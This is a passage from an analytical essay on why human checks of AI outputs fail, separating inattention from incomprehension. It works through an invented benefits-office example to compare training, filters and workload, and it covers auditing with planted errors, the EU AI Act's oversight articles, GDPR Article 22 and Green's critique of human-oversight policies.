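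This behaviour is reasonable because checking is worthwhile only if *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *c*. Suppose one page in 200 contains a fault that would cost the reader $1,000, and reading a page carefully takes $2 worth of effort. A reader who would recognise 80% of the faults saves an average of $4 per page by reading carefully. One who would recognise 10% saves only 50 cents, which is less than the effort is worth, and is better off stopping.

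There is little direct evidence for this. Most people have clicked "I agree" without reading the terms, but incomprehension may not be the reason, since the terms are also long, people can rarely change them, and little usually happens to those who accept them. It is also hard to tell whether people ignore a safety warning because they don't understand it or because they have seen it many times.

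Programmers' descriptions of their own habits give the idea some support. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants checked less when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. One accepted the agent's code because redoing the work independently would have taken too long. But other results point the other way. In Wen and colleagues' study, students spent slightly longer judging programs that were harder to read. In the silent-defect experiment, people spent more time on the scheduling task, which nearly all of them got wrong, than on the billing task. Perhaps people keep trying during ten minutes of a paid experiment but give up after a month of similar work at their jobs.

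To separate the two failures, researchers could plant the same obvious error, such as a wrong date, in two versions of a contract of equal length, one in dense legal language and one in plain language. If readers who know the correct date miss the error more often in the dense version, the difficulty of the text has made them stop checking.

### Long code changes and too many papers

A long code change written by AI can cause both failures at once. Reviewers skim because much of it is routine, and they may not understand the rest. If they carefully read the code containing half of the faults and would recognise half of those faults, they catch 25% of the total. If either figure rises to 80%, they catch 40%, and if both do, they catch 64%. A smaller code change could improve both figures because reviewers have less to read and keep in mind.

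Judging difficult code is also tiring. In *When Help Hurts* (2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang studied the burden of verifying code from AI assistants. According to CHI 2026 map's review, the paper measures this hidden burden, separates out the effects of the interface, and connects the burden to stress and fatigue. After spending an hour trying to follow one difficult change, someone may have little attention left for the next, even if it is easy.

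The effects can also build up from one change to another. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, uses the term "cognitive debt" for the growing gap between what a program does and what its owners understand. Once they no longer understand how the core of an application works, they can't reason confidently about it, and planning new features gets harder. A reviewer who accepted last month's change without understanding it is then less able to judge this month's, however carefully they read it.

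Computer scientists have begun to address the same combination in research papers. The programme committee of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules for 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and an author of each paper must explain it on video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

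The cap is meant to address the volume of submissions, but it has not kept the total down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier editions. There might have been even more without the cap, but reviewers still have far more to read than before, and so more reason to skim.

The video tests the author's comprehension, not the reviewer's. This is sensible, because an author who can't explain a proof probably couldn't have checked it, and a reviewer can often hear that an explanation is confused before finding the error in the proof. An author could still rehearse a script written by AI, and a good speaker may seem to understand more than they do. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but asking them for 1,665 submissions would take a great deal of time. The same idea could work for code if a team refused any change that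 its submitter couldn't explain.

### Is incomprehension just a very expensive check?

Given enough time, the programmer who couldn't follow the billing code could study the language and the company's accounts until the missing refunds were obvious. A patient could go to dental school before agreeing to a filling. If study can make anything checkable, perhaps a comprehension failure is only an attention failure that would take much more work to avoid.

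Explanations such as a highlighted route through a maze help people catch errors simply by making answers quicker to check. Loss of skill makes checking slower, since a check that takes a practised reviewer two minutes might take a month for someone who has to relearn the subject first. The time needed increases gradually, with no obvious point at which checking goes from taking too long to being impossible.

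But attention costs something for every item, while most of the cost of learning comes once, in advance. Suppose learning a programming language well enough to review it takes 200 hours at $60 an hour, or $12,000. That is too much to spend on reviewing one piece of code, but over 5,000 reviews it comes to $2.40 each. Two minutes of attention costs $2 at the same rate, and it costs as much on the five-thousandth review as on the first. An employer who considers only the cost of attention might offer a bonus for every careful review when it would be better to pay for a course or a different reviewer.

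People are also bad at noticing when they need to learn more. Those who missed a silent defect were usually confident that their code was right, so they had not deliberately chosen to skip further study. Bored people can often tell that they have skipped something, though not always. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted that on a very busy day they might not notice they had stopped thinking about the work.

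In some cases, no amount of study would help, as with the mammograms that showed no sign of a later cancer. Saying that checking these cases takes too much effort hides the fact that the information is missing.

The objection does show that the distinction depends on how long the checker has. With an hour instead of three minutes, Wen and colleagues' freelancers might have recognised many of the errors they missed. It makes sense to call a miss a comprehension failure if the checker could not have recognised the error in the time allowed. An employer who gives an expert five minutes to review four hundred lines of code can therefore cause a comprehension failure in someone who understands the subject.

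## Designing and auditing a human check

An employer decides how long checkers have, how many items they get and what they see on the screen, so it can cause or prevent either kind of failure. In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system to assess 10,000 claims for housing support a month. The system recommends approving or refusing each claim, and an officer confirms or changes the recommendation. About 100 recommendations a month are wrong. Half of the errors are blatant, such as a monthly wage recorded as a weekly one, and half are subtle, such as a misapplied rule about income from a lodger.

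The office has planted errors in routine work and repeated the test when officers were paying attention. It estimates that officers look properly at 42% of claims and, when they do, recognise 95% of blatant errors and 50% of subtle ones. It could get them to look properly at 90% of claims, train them to recognise 80% of subtle errors, or do both.

| | Blatant errors caught | Subtle errors caught | Total |
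|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 × 0.42 × 0.95 = 19.95 | 50 × 0.42 × 0.50 = 10.50 | about 30 |
| More attention | 50 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 42.75 | 50 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 22.50 | about 65 |
| Training | 50 × 0.42 × 0.95 = 19.95 | 50 × 0.42 × 0.80 = 16.80 | about 37 |
| Both | 50 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 42.75 | 50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 36.00 | about 79 |

On its own, training adds only about six catches a month, because officers don't look properly at most of the claims where they could use it. Once they look properly at 90% of claims, the same training adds 13 or 14. The office should therefore improve officers' attention first.

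### When most errors are subtle

Blatant errors tend to disappear as AI systems improve, so the office may later face 10 blatant errors and 90 subtle ones. The table shows how many it would catch, depending on how many of the subtle errors officers recognise before training.

| | Even mix, 50% recognised | Mostly subtle, 50% recognised | Mostly subtle, 20% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 | 23 | 12 |
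| More attention | 65 | 49 | 25 |
| Training to 80% | 37 | 34 | 34 |
| Both | 79 | 73 | 73 |

Changing the mix of subtle and blatant errors narrows the gap between the two remedies, but attention still comes out ahead of training. Training comes out ahead only if, under the changed mix, officers also start out recognising fewer than about 32% of the subtle errors. With an even mix, attention would come out ahead even if officers recognised no subtle errors at all, because it would help them catch so many more blatant ones.

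The same calculation applies when some errors do more harm than others. If a subtle error does nine times as much damage as a blatant one, the office should treat an even mix of the two as if 90% of the errors were subtle.

### What the extra attention costs

If reading a claim properly takes two minutes, officers now spend 140 hours a month on the 4,200 claims they read. Reading 9,000 would take 300 hours, so the office would need roughly one more full-time officer. If officers wrongly query 10% of the sound claims they read, false alarms would also rise from about 416 a month to 891.

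A filter takes less officer time. Suppose software picks out 4,000 claims that include 90 of the 100 errors, and officers read 90% of those claims. That takes 120 hours, less than they spend now, and catches about 59 errors. False alarms fall to about 352, although the real figure would probably be higher because a filter selects claims that look odd. Training the officers as well would raise the number of errors caught to about 71.

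The office should make these changes a few months apart and plant errors after each one. Officers now catch about 40 of every 100 blatant planted errors and 21 of every 100 subtle ones. If the filter gets them to look at 90% of the claims they receive, those figures should rise to about 86 and 45. Training should then raise the subtle figure to 72 without changing the blatant one. If officers don't catch more blatant errors after the filter is introduced, they are still skipping claims, and training them on lodgers' income won't fix that.

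### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | First remedy | Remedy that would be wasted | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers skip claims | Send them fewer claims, chosen by risk | A course on the rules | They catch more planted blatant errors in routine work |
| Officers look but can't recognise the error | Training, a specialist, or a critic that points out specific flaws | Breaks and bonuses | They catch more subtle errors in an attentive session |
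| Officers know enough but have too little time | A lower quota | A course on the rules | They catch more when only the time limit changes |
| Officers want too much evidence before objecting | Honest feedback on what they missed | A course on the rules | Catches and false alarms both rise, while d′ stays about the same |
| Officers notice errors but don't report them | Stop penalising objections | Breaks, training and filters | Recorded objections match what officers say privately |
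| The screen leaves out a document they need | Show the document | Training and reminders | Attentive officers catch more with the new screen |
| Nobody available can recognise the error | Limit the task, make decisions reversible, or don't delegate it | A second officer with the same training | Fewer claimants suffer lasting harm |

A check can have several of these problems at once. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs self-control, epistemic access, fitting intentions and causal power all at once. If the trained and attentive officers who recognise 79 errors report only 80% of them, the office corrects 63.

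Sterz and colleagues argue that competence makes an overseer more likely to meet the four conditions but isn't one of them. An expert who is exhausted or has no working override button is still ineffective. They also warn about role conflicts, as when a hiring manager has to invite only the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. The benefits officers have a similar conflict if their bonus depends on how many claims they clear.

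Better jobs may improve motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, says that designers can't stop someone with bad intentions, but that satisfying work should make good intentions more likely. The paper offers design proposals, so the office would still have to test whether happier officers catch more errors.

### When neither remedy is enough

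With the filter and the training in place, 29 errors a month still get through. Even if officers read all 10,000 claims with perfect attention, 12 or 13 errors would get through. An office that can't accept this many wrong decisions has to change what it delegates.

It could limit the AI system to claims it handles well. Suppose 40 of the 50 subtle errors occur in the 800 claims from self-employed people. If officers decide those claims themselves, the errors that get through on the rest fall to about 15. This is worthwhile only if the officers make fewer than 14 mistakes on the 800. At 20 minutes a claim, the work would also take them 267 hours a month, more than twice as long as all the checking.

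Making decisions reversible may be cheaper. The office could keep paying existing claimants who dispute a refusal until someone has reviewed it. Some money would go to claims that the system was right to refuse, but a family would not lose its home over a misread payslip.

Some decisions should not be delegated. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) suggests asking how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. Who could check the result also matters. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts three fields: in software, programs can test the output and errors surface quickly; in law, a qualified practitioner has to assess it; and in long-range planning,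 nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

### Perfect records that hide a useless check

Suppose the officers approve every recommendation in four seconds without opening the file. At the end of the month, the office has 10,000 decisions, each with an officer's name and the time of approval. It also has training certificates, a written procedure and complete system logs. About 99% of the decisions are right because the AI system was right, and nobody has reported an error. A team that caught 71 errors would have a messier record, with delays, reversed recommendations and false alarms.

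Companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Requiring some disagreement doesn't solve the problem. Green notes that official guidance sometimes treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. If the benefits office therefore told officers to override 5% of recommendations, the officers could comply by picking 500 at random, which would correct about five errors and spoil about 495 sound decisions.

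An auditor should ask for evidence that the check catches errors:

- Results from planted errors in routine work, separated by how obvious the errors were, along with false alarms and the name of whoever chose the errors.
- The same officers' results when they were rested, warned and unhurried.
- The number of claims each officer handles in a day, and how long it takes to read one properly. An officer with 400 claims in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each.
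- A few objections followed to the end, including what happened to the officer who raised them.
- The screen that officers use. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer may need to understand a system's input as well as its output, and an officer who can't open the payslip can't notice that the wage is wrong.
- Successful appeals, matched to the officers who approved the original decisions.
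- Tests of any filter, with at least some cases chosen by someone other than its supplier. Bengio and colleagues warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.
- A live demonstration that an officer can override a decision and stop the system.

An auditor with only a day should plant 20 blatant errors, with their effects disabled. Officers as inattentive as those in the example would catch about eight. The chance that they would catch none is about 1 in 27,000, so catching none is strong evidence that nobody is looking.

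### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them for human oversight. Article 26 covers the deployers who use them, such as the benefits office. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages.

| Provision | Requirement | Which failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it | Mainly comprehension |
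| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Attention, but only by raising awareness |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Comprehension |
| 14(4)(d) and (e) | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | Neither |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately verify a match from remote biometric identification | Both, if they really work separately |
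| 26(2) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Comprehension, and attention only if "support" includes enough time |
| 26(5) | Deployers monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents | Neither directly |
| 26(6) | Deployers keep the system's logs for at least six months | Neither |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The Act mentions this bias by name, which is unusual for a law, and makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness is a weak remedy, judging by research Green cites in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Act singles out one psychological problem when exhaustion and lack of motivation matter too.

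The larger gap concerns workload. A provider can build a clear screen with a working stop button, but the deployer decides whether an officer sees 50 claims a day or 400, and Article 26 sets no limit. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 specifies what share of errors a check should catch, although Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what that means, and propose their four conditions as a definition. They note that the law contains little about fitting intentions, though the threat of fines gives companies a reason to comply.

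*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but needs a test such as planting errors to find out whether anyone would press it.

These two articles don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that starts using a system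 in mid-2027 could have three years before it has to comply with either article.

Under the same regulation, companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but they must take measures to support that understanding. For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) still requires competent overseers.

Technical standards might eventually make the requirements more specific, and companies that follow official ones can presume they comply. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they had by then published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

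### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

The benefits office must already comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Read literally, this would let an organisation avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve".

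Regulators have tried to prevent rubber-stamping. Green quotes 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and 2020 guidance from the British regulator that a rubber stamp doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. Across seven such policies and guidance documents, Green finds three elements of "meaningful" involvement. The reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm reaches its results, and consider all the relevant information. A reviewer can have the authority to disagree but lack the comprehension to understand the algorithm or the attention to consider all the information.

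None of those documents defines "meaningful" precisely. In the example, officers sign every decision but look properly at only 42% of the claims, so a court could conclude that the decisions on the other 58% were automated. The filter has a similar legal risk, since it leaves 6,000 claims unread. The office could reduce this risk by sending every refusal to an officer, but officers would then have more to read.

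### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies and related documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for meaningful involvement. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

Policies that require human oversight assume that people can reliably oversee algorithms, but most of the evidence suggests they can't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and these overrides have increased detention and racial disparities.

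A promise of human oversight also makes a bad algorithm seem safe enough to use. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consult a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if the scores aren't allowed to affect a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they are, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

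When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person at the end of the process. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had said earlier that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose and sold the system bore more of the responsibility.

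Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring the system afterwards.

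The demand for evidence is right, but a laboratory test could be badly misleading because officials who know that researchers are testing them will probably pay attention. In the benefits example, attentive officers would catch 72 or 73 of the 100 errors, and the office might reasonably adopt the system on that basis, even though officers catch only 30 in routine work. A laboratory test can reveal comprehension failures before anyone gets hurt, but finding attention failures requires planting errors in routine work. This could be done during a trial period in which nobody acts on the system's recommendations until a second team has decided the same claims independently.

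Green's pessimism about people also goes further than the evidence in some areas. Much of it concerns predictions about human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and a reviewer often can't tell that a particular prediction is wrong, whereas an officer can check a recorded wage against a payslip. Green also mentions an exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But Green's proposal doesn't depend on people always failing, since an agency whose staff can do the job should be able to show it.

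### Accountability and appeal

A human check may be worth having even if it catches few errors. A claimant can ask a named officer for reasons, and a court can question that officer. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness in terms of reducing risk, but accept that oversight can have other aims, including accountability.

Like complaints to Congress, appeals save reviewers from reading through a long run of sound decisions, but they correct only a small share of the errors. Suppose 30 of the errors that get past the officers are wrongful refusals. If a fifth of those claimants appeal and reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes, about five of the 30 get their money. People who received too much are unlikely to appeal. Green adds that many people don't know how to ask for a review.

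Signing a decision does not make someone fairly accountable for it. Sterz and colleagues hold that overseers are morally responsible only if they have enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation and enough self-control to act. An officer who has 63 seconds per claim and no access to the payslip lacks at least some of these. Blaming that officer for a wrong refusal lets the managers who set the quota and bought the system avoid answering for it.

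An office can therefore reasonably keep human reviewers to hear appeals and explain decisions, as long as it gives them the time and authority to change the outcome. It shouldn't count them as protection against the AI system's errors until it has measured how many of those errors they catch.
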